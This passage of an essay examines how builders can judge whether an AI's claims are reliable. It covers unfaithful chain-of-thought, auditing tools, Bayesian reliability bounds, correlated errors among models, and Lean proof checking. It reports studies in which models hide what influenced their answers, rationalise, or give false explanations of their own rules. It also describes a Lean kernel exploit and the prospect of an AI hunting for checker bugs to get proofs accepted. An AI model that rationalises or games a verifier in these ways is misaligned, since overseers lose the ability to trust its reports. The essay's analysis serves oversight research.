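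Suppose an AI makes a terrible mistake only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the mistake happens once in 100 million inputs. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 million runs without a mistake to support a rate that low. An inspector who knew the mechanism could measure how often each condition holds on about a million inputs and multiply the two rates. Multiplying works only if the conditions are independent, which the inspector would have to learn from the mechanism. If they always occur together, the mistake happens once in 10,000 inputs.

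Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, worked out in detail how a very small network, with a single layer, adds numbers, and so found a rare kind of sum that it handled badly. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives 77778 + 22222 as an example. The last digits produce a carry and the other columns each add up to 9, so the carry has to pass through all of them. Roughly one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers is like this, so a test of 3,000 random sums would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including such a pair. But someone who knows the mechanism can write one down immediately. Nobody understands the mechanisms of commercial models nearly as completely.

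### The written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than the explanation of 36 + 59, which came after the answer, because the model can use what it has already written to work out the next step. However, the text may still leave out whatever decided the answer.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one of the answers. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 model 39%. An inspector who finds no mention of an improper influence therefore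 has very little evidence that there was none.

Written reasoning can also be rationalisation, which is worse than being incomplete. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a mathematics problem in which Claude first settled on a result, then worked out steps that would lead to it. Yudkowsky's builder worried about this kind of rationalisation and looked for a function that did it, but found none. Claude rationalised here even though its source code has no such function either.

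These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues investigated models that write out their reasoning and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even after reading that reasoning. In some cases the reasoning was misleading. They also trained models to predict how changes to a question would affect their own answers. The models did this fairly well, but a different model trained on the same information predicted the first model's behaviour just as accurately. This suggests that a model's account of itself can be useful without coming from any special access to its own workings, though the models in this comparison were small and the result may not hold for larger ones.

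In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools improved predictions of the model's decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit. The tools that helped measured how much each part of the input affected the decision, while the others mostly detected what the input was about.

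In practice, an auditor doesn't know which group a model belongs to. But the auditor can test a stated reason the way Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma, by changing the factor given as the reason and asking the model again.

### Is it necessary to look inside?

Results like these might lead someone to give up on looking inside models. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that understanding how it works is neither. Shen treats an AI as a tool, so trusting it means expecting it to behave in a certain way. If we know exactly what behaviour we want and can run the model on the right inputs, we can measure whether we get it. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen concedes that understanding a model can reduce the testing needed, and can help when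 people cannot state precisely what they want from it.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to a question would be most likely to cause a failure, retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and study how it works internally. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how the developer built the model, including its training data.

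The auditing games partly support each side. The team that could only talk to the model lost, as Casper and colleagues would expect, but the winners had the training data as well as the weights. In AuditBench, the best tools didn't read the model's internal activity, which supports Shen's view. However, some of them forced the model to begin its answer with the auditor's words or made it write the user's side of the conversation, which an outsider with an ordinary chat window can't do.

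Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what looking inside can add. Let *I* be the information that a tool gives about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the auditor can already learn from its other answers and explanations. Then the tool can improve the accuracy of the best possible prediction by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2}.$$

An improvement of five percentage points requires *I* to be at least 0.005, on a scale where the result of a coin toss provides about 0.69. If the auditor can ask the model the new question, the tool adds nothing because there is nothing left to predict. This is Shen's argument in mathematical form, and it seems right for predicting behaviour.

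But the builder already knows what the AI says about tails and wants to know whether it is true. Nobody can grade the answer, so Shen's direct measurement is impossible here, and the builder has to infer the AI's reliability from other evidence, which could include its internal activity. The AI says it has seen the tails with its own cameras. An inspector could suppress the activity that carries the camera images and ask about the tails again. If the AI were just as sure as before, its certainty would not have come from seeing them. If it became unsure, the inspector would know that the images mattered, but not that the AI had interpreted them correctly.

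## Do several kinds of checking add up?

Every way of checking an AI misses some flaws, so a careful builder will use more than one. Yudkowsky's builder read the code, watched the AI's thoughts, kept a record of its answers and gave it subsystems that correct one another. If each of these four safeguards independently missed one flaw in ten, only one flaw in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if they all missed the same flaws, one in ten would still get through.

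### A review followed by tests

Suppose that a code review leaves the builder 90% sure that the AI has no systematic flaw, and the AI then answers 200 test questions without an error. Let *t* be the share of test questions that the flaw would spoil if there were one. A flawed AI gets through the test with probability (1 − *t*)²⁰⁰, while an AI that never errs is certain to, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{200 clean answers}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-t)^{200}}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-t)^{200}}.$$

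A flaw that spoils 1% of test questions would probably have shown up, so the probability that it exists falls from 10% to about 1.5%. If it spoils only 0.1%, the probability falls to about 8%. If it affects only subjects that the test left out, *t* is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

A builder who skipped the review and gave the AI even odds of having the 0.1% flaw would still think the flaw 45% likely after the same 200 answers. For untested subjects, the review is the builder's only evidence.

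In the story, though, the builder knows of two errors, so nobody can be 90% sure that the AI is infallible. "No flaw" must therefore mean that the AI is soundly calibrated in every subject. This makes the tests less informative, because errors caused by a flaw can look like ordinary ones. The table compares 200 clean answers with the record in the story. In the last column, a sound AI errs 1% of the time, and a flaw adds further errors.

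| Test questions the flaw spoils | Chance of a flaw after 200 clean answers | Chance of a flaw after two errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| none | 10% | 10% |

A flaw that survived the review is often harder than others to catch in testing, and the calculation doesn't account for this either. Suppose that before the review there was a 20% chance of an obvious flaw and a 20% chance of an obscure one, but never both. The review misses 5% of obvious flaws and half of obscure ones. The obvious flaw would spoil the answers to 1% of test questions, and the obscure one 0.1%. After a clean review and 200 clean answers, the chance of a flaw is about 12%, nearly all of it from the obscure kind. A builder who knew only each method's average miss rate, and multiplied the two, would put the chance at 8%.

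The error can also go the other way. Reviews and tests work best together when flaws that are hard to find by one method are easy to find by the other. The bug in Java's search routine almost never appeared in tests, but a reader who knew how Java stores numbers could have found it. A reviewer who shares the designer's misunderstanding will see nothing wrong with the code, but a few wrong answers in tests may expose it.

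### The worst prior that the builder can't rule out

The builder may be able to defend the figure of 90%, perhaps from experience with similar reviews, but still have no idea what *t* is. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible error rate, so the builder would have to make most of them up. Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced in 2011, requires only the probabilities that an assessor can defend. The assessor considers every prior consistent with those probabilities, updates each one on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

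Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the general solution for software that either handles a request correctly or fails. In the simplest case, a builder is 90% sure that the AI never errs and does not specify how the other 10% is spread across possible error rates. After 200 correct answers, the builder wants to know the chance that the next one will be wrong. A common flaw would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one would probably not spoil the next answer. The chance of an error is highest, at about one in 5,100, when the flaw is between these extremes and spoils about one answer in 190.

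For the next thousand answers, the worst flaw is rarer, affecting about one answer in 540, and the chance of at least one error is about 6%. If the AI answers questions forever, the worst flaw is so rare that 200 tests provide no evidence about it, and the chance of an eventual error is still 10%. Each figure is based on a different hypothetical flaw. Salako and Muhammad point out that these priors don't represent what the assessor believes, and that a prior that is cautious for one question may not be for another.

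A single observed error removes the guarantee. It proves that the AI is not infallible, so the 90% no longer counts, and the builder never ruled out that an imperfect AI is wrong nearly every time. The worst-case probability of even one more correct answer is then zero, however many the AI has already given. Salako and Muhammad defend this seemingly absurd result as an accurate reflection of how little the assessor was willing to commit to. The assessor can avoid this result by also finding evidence that the AI is probably very reliable even if it isn't perfect. Yudkowsky's builder, with two known errors, would need that evidence from the start.

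More cautious assumptions also require more tests. An assessor who considers all error rates equally likely needs 4,602 successes in a row to be about 99% sure of 46 more. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who accepts only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of error rate needs 46,861. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Asking ten times as many questions may be practical for an AI that answers quickly, provided that somebody can mark the answers.

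### When success becomes suspicious

These calculations assume that each test result is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about that assumption. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one request in 100,000, and wants to know how confident to be in a weaker limit of one in 10,000. As the system passes more tests without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the weaker limit rises at first, then begins to fall.

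The reason is that even a good system should fail eventually. As the run of successes gets longer, it becomes harder to explain by a system that fails once in 100,000 requests, and relatively easier to explain by a worse system that has faced only easy tests, or whose failures the marker keeps missing. If the system might be perfect, confidence doesn't fall, but it does stop rising. Let *θ* be the probability of perfection, *φ* the probability that successes tend to come together, and *b* the limit on the failure rate. The worst-case confidence then levels off at

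$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\varphi}.$$

With *θ* at 90%, *φ* at 5% and a very small *b*, that is about 95%, and further successes will not raise it.

The same can happen with an AI that reports 1% uncertainty. If it is well calibrated, its chance of getting 3,000 such claims right in a row is about one in 12 trillion. A builder who saw such a streak should conclude either that the AI is underconfident or that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would. So the two known errors in the story are useful because they show that the builder's test could catch an error, at least in the subjects where they occurred.

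### A simple system behind a complicated one

Engineers can sometimes legitimately multiply small probabilities if they have two systems and one of them is simple enough. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought anyone could plausibly claim that so much code had no mistakes. The system was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

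Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complicated system A and the simple one B. They don't try to estimate how often B fails. They ask how probable it is that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The reactor is safe if A works on this occasion, and also if B is perfect. It is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If *p*_A is A's failure rate and *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect,

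$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The last step is valid because whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B. Once we know the two probabilities, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail today. The step wouldn't be valid for two failure rates, because a situation that is hard for A may also be hard for B.

An assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and some mistakes could affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes. With *C* at one in 100,000, *p*_A at one in 1,000 and *p*_B at one in 100, the bound is

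$$C + p_A \times p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If both systems improve, *C* soon accounts for nearly all the risk. Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft emergency of this kind. An Airbus A340 had two computers managing its fuel, and the one that appeared healthier was in control. On a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, a fault kept the controlling computer's commands from reaching the pumps, and two engines stopped while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The redundancy was of little use because the rule for deciding which computer was healthy was wrong.

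Doubt about the estimates can also raise the probability of failure far above their product. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) considers an assessor who is 99% confident that A fails less than once in 1,000 times, and 99.9% confident that B has less than a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000. If the assessor knows nothing about how the two doubts are related, the worst-case probability of failure is about 20 in 10,000, twice the limit claimed for A alone.

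The bound does not apply to a single AI that has passed both kinds of inspection, because there is no second system to step in when the AI is wrong. If tests suggest a 1% error rate and the review leaves a 10% chance of a flaw, the builder cannot multiply the two figures to get an error rate of 0.1%, because the 1% is already the estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

The right way to calculate the probability that a single, possibly perfect system fails is to multiply the probability that it has a flaw by the probability that it fails if it has one. A flawed AI might be wrong every time, in which case the second probability is 1 and the builder's estimate is still the original 10%.

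To use Littlewood and Rushby's bound, a builder would need a separate system B that could veto the AI's false claims about tails and was simple enough to be plausibly perfect. A system that vetoed every surprising claim would be easy to write, but it would block surprising truths along with surprising falsehoods.

### Why redundant systems fail together

Yudkowsky's builder did include redundant subsystems of different designs. In a similar arrangement, which engineers call N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities had written the versions without communicating with each other, but the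 versions often failed on the same inputs.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, so sloppy work does not explain their shared failures. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of those failures.

A simple model shows how much it matters that some questions are harder than others. Give each question *x* a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the probability that a randomly chosen system gets it wrong. Averaged over all questions, this is the ordinary error rate *p*. If two systems are developed separately, both are wrong on question *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so over all questions

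$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The systems are independent overall only if every question is equally hard. For example, suppose all errors fall on a tenth of the questions, where each system is independently wrong 10% of the time. Each then has an overall error rate of 1%. If they were independent overall, both would be wrong on one question in 10,000. Instead, both are wrong on one in 1,000, ten times as often.

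Voting would still help here. With three such systems, the majority would be wrong on 0.28% of questions, much less than the 1% for a single system, though independent errors would have given 0.03%. But if every system failed on the same 1% of questions, voting would not help at all. Similarly, if all the subsystems shared a flaw in how they handle tails, they would agree on the same wrong answers, and voting would not correct them.

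If the systems differ in design, each has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions replaces the variance. It could be negative if what is hard for one design is easy for the other, but Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to establish this with high confidence for particular systems. Measuring how often two systems fail together requires observing joint failures, which takes about as long as testing the combined system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft require.

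The formula also explains the earlier example of the obvious and obscure flaws if we replace questions with flaws and systems with methods of inspection. Some flaws are harder to find than others, so a review and a test that are each quite good can miss the same ones.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed a first test. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

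Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. They instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For most compact triangles the two circles are the same, but for a long, flat triangle the second can be enormous. Using a different company's agent or a different programming language did not prevent the error.

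Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 131. More than half of all the individual failures came from one bad program that failed over 10,000 times, and voting is very effective against a program like that. It doesn't help when two of the three share a mistake, and some groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the percentage fell below 30 when one model wrote all the programs.

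### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Programs have to run, which removes some errors, but answers to ordinary questions don't go through that check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so progress may not solve the problem.

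Newer tests have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. Majority voting therefore did worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

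$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation would never be worth more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

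There is some reason to discount these figures. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Mathematics problems have more definite answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 of them to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. The true figure could be a little lower, because an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the problems.

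Chen explains that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. For example, three systems might each be wrong half the time, with any two both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. With these same pairwise figures, the three are never all wrong at once if the number of wrong systems is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if it is always odd.

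The form of the question also mattered. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. When he removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, every model got the same ten wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. An AI that brings up tails unprompted has no list of options to guess from.

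### Agreement inside and out

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that reading models' internal activity gave evidence no more independent than their answers did. The study asked 15 models whether various statements were true, and compared their answers with readings from a simple instrument designed to detect from a model's activity whether a statement is true. When a statement was false, two models both accepted it in their answers 13.3% of the time, while the readings from both models accepted it 9.1% of the time. The readings did better only because each was more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

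Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between the readings' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another version of the instrument. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that each model's accuracy matters more than its family. Correlation can still make a large difference in principle. If one model accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false statement 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if their errors are correlated.

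Researchers have also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both has made a mistake. But the check misses a model that says yes only to the second question, because its answers are wrong but consistent.

Suppose the builder consults a second AI from another company, and it also says that people have tails. Let *a* be the chance that it would say so if people did have tails, and *c* the chance that it would say so if they didn't and the first AI was mistaken. Its agreement multiplies the odds that people have tails by *a*/*c*. If *a* is 10% and *c* is 0.1%, the odds rise a hundredfold, but if *c* is 5%, they only double.

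The measurements of shared errors can't give a value for *c* for this claim, because they come from questions with known answers. Nearly everything people have written implies that people have no tails, so training on human writing should push both AIs towards denying that they do. If both asserted that people have tails, it would be more surprising than a shared mistake about Colombian law, unless both companies had rewarded their models for startling claims about human blindness. The builder would learn very little if the second AI denied the claim. With *a* at 10% and *c* at 0.1%, a denial lowers the odds that people have tails by only about a tenth, because the second AI would probably deny it whether or not it was true.

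## Can the answers be checked instead of the reasoner?

Builders use tests, code review and tools for reading activations to try to establish that an AI reasons well, so that they can infer that its answers are right. For some problems, such as factoring a long number, they can check the answer directly instead. A successful check shows that the answer is right even if the AI found it by luck and is wrong about everything else.

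The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made a general theory of this in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Suppose a program P has given an answer for some input. A program checker for P may toss coins and run P on other inputs, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is right about every input, the checker almost certainly accepts the answer.
- If P's answer for this input is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects it.

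If P is right about this input but wrong about others, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be substantially faster than any program that solves the problem from scratch. This saves time, but they required it mainly because a checker without enough time to solve the problem must work differently from P, and so is less likely to repeat P's mistakes. A second AI that answers the same question doesn't give this protection, because AIs often share errors.

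### Freivalds' test

The best-known example is older than the theory. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the AI has multiplied two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and gives *C* as the product. Repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test goes as follows.

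1. Make a column *r* of *n* numbers, tossing a coin to decide whether each is 0 or 1.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two final columns are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a table by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so a round takes about 3*n*². A correct *C* always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*. Here is a small case in which the AI has got the last number wrong, giving 51 instead of 50:

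$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both coins give 1, then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the test rejects *C*. If the second coin gives 0, the wrong number is multiplied by zero and the test misses the error, so two of the four possible columns expose it.

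No error of any size does better than that. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* contains some number *d* that is not zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th entry of *Dr* is then

$$d\,r_j + s,$$

where *s* depends only on the other coins. Whatever *s* is, this cannot be zero both when *r*ⱼ is 0 and when it is 1, because the two results differ by *d*. So at least one of the two outcomes of that coin exposes the error, and a round misses it with probability at most one half. Twenty rounds all miss it with probability at most

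$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

For tables with 10,000 rows, twenty rounds take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a test score can give. By the rule of three, the builder would need about three million correct answers to support an error rate of one in a million, and the figure would apply only to the average question. Freivalds' figure applies to every pair of tables and every wrong answer, however they were chosen, because the chance comes only from the checker's coin tosses. The guarantee holds even if the AI is unreliable, dishonest or has changed since yesterday, as long as it commits to *C* before the checker tosses the coins. An AI that knew *r* in advance could invent a wrong *C* that passes.

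### The mathematics of 2026

Checking helps most when answers are hard to find and easy to verify, and the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be an extreme case. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. Mathematicians can test the condition about neighbours by calculating the Jacobian determinant, which has to be a nonzero constant.

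In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable led its users to this map:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm at once. Yet *F* sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). This is obvious for the first point. For the second, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the top line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines cancel to zero. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions or more, though still open in two. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search highly unlikely to find such a map, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish together. But people can check the map without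 knowing whether Fable is good at algebra. By the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also verified the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Most theorems can't be checked with a counterexample or other short certificate. A formal proof, like those used to verify software, can be checked instead. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe in *Lean* as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

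In August, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic released the proof in September. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. After Andrew Wiles presented his own proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took more than a year to repair it.

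The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a second false statement because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. These errors would alarm an examiner who wanted to trust the agents' judgement, but they hardly matter for the theorem, because a false lemma has no valid proof and the kernel would have rejected any attempt at one.

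In October, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 24 days, produced 43.1 million lines, and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. One problem was serious enough that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove a major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

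### Can the proof checker be wrong?

Anyone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on the checker, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and what people take it to mean. All three have failed since 2025, although none of the failures affects the results above.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of certain definitions, where the proof had hidden a meaningless expression. The same trick could be used to prove anything, including that true is false. Developers released a fix within days.

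A second checker called nanoda, written separately in another programming language, had also accepted the proof. It inspected the part that the kernel had skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. Lean (2026) warned that the trick also worked against comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs from people who might cheat.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that when researchers then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in security, nanoda caught every further mistake they found. Both have a point, because two checkers with different bugs protect very well against an accidental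 error, which would have to hit both bugs at once, but less well against someone who keeps looking for a proof that both accept, since that search favours proofs that exploit bugs in both.

An AI under pressure to produce proofs might carry out such a search. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. He still had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and prove that it never accepts a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

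De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that the proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. This is partly circular, but for con-leche to accept a false proof, a bug in the official kernel would need to have let through a false proof about con-leche, and con-leche would need a bug of its own. A flaw in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another language with a different compiler.

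### Are the axioms safe?

A proof can be valid and still depend on an assumption that nobody should make. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the code used a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece from far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The code used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

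The kernel made no mistake here. The proof used a command that assumes, as an extra axiom, that compiled code gives correct results, and in this case the code gave a wrong one. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have shown a fourth alongside the usual three. The Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the usual three.

The usual foundations could themselves be contradictory, but few mathematicians worry about this. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore mean a contradiction in the set theory too.

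### Does the theorem mean what it appears to mean?

This is the hardest of the three to check, because no program can compare a formal statement with what its writer meant. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One could write the theorem as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

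That slip would do little harm, since no proof of it could pass. Misstatements that happen to be true are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. He asked for a difference of zero instead of an exact sum, which made 3 + 3 count as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six checks he ran accepted the proof, correctly, because it did prove the statement as written. Yet 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all but one of the 999,998 numbers he examined.

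How much this matters depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and the agents' final result also implies the version in Mathlib, the library that Lean's users have written and reviewed. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that these definitions were right was that the proof existed, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A definition that covered too many groups would be harder to detect this way.

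People may also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it would. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a related complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. They argue that the Lean proof does not follow the written one and so gives no assurance that the written one is sound. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but one valid proof is enough to establish the theorem.

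### Questioning the prover

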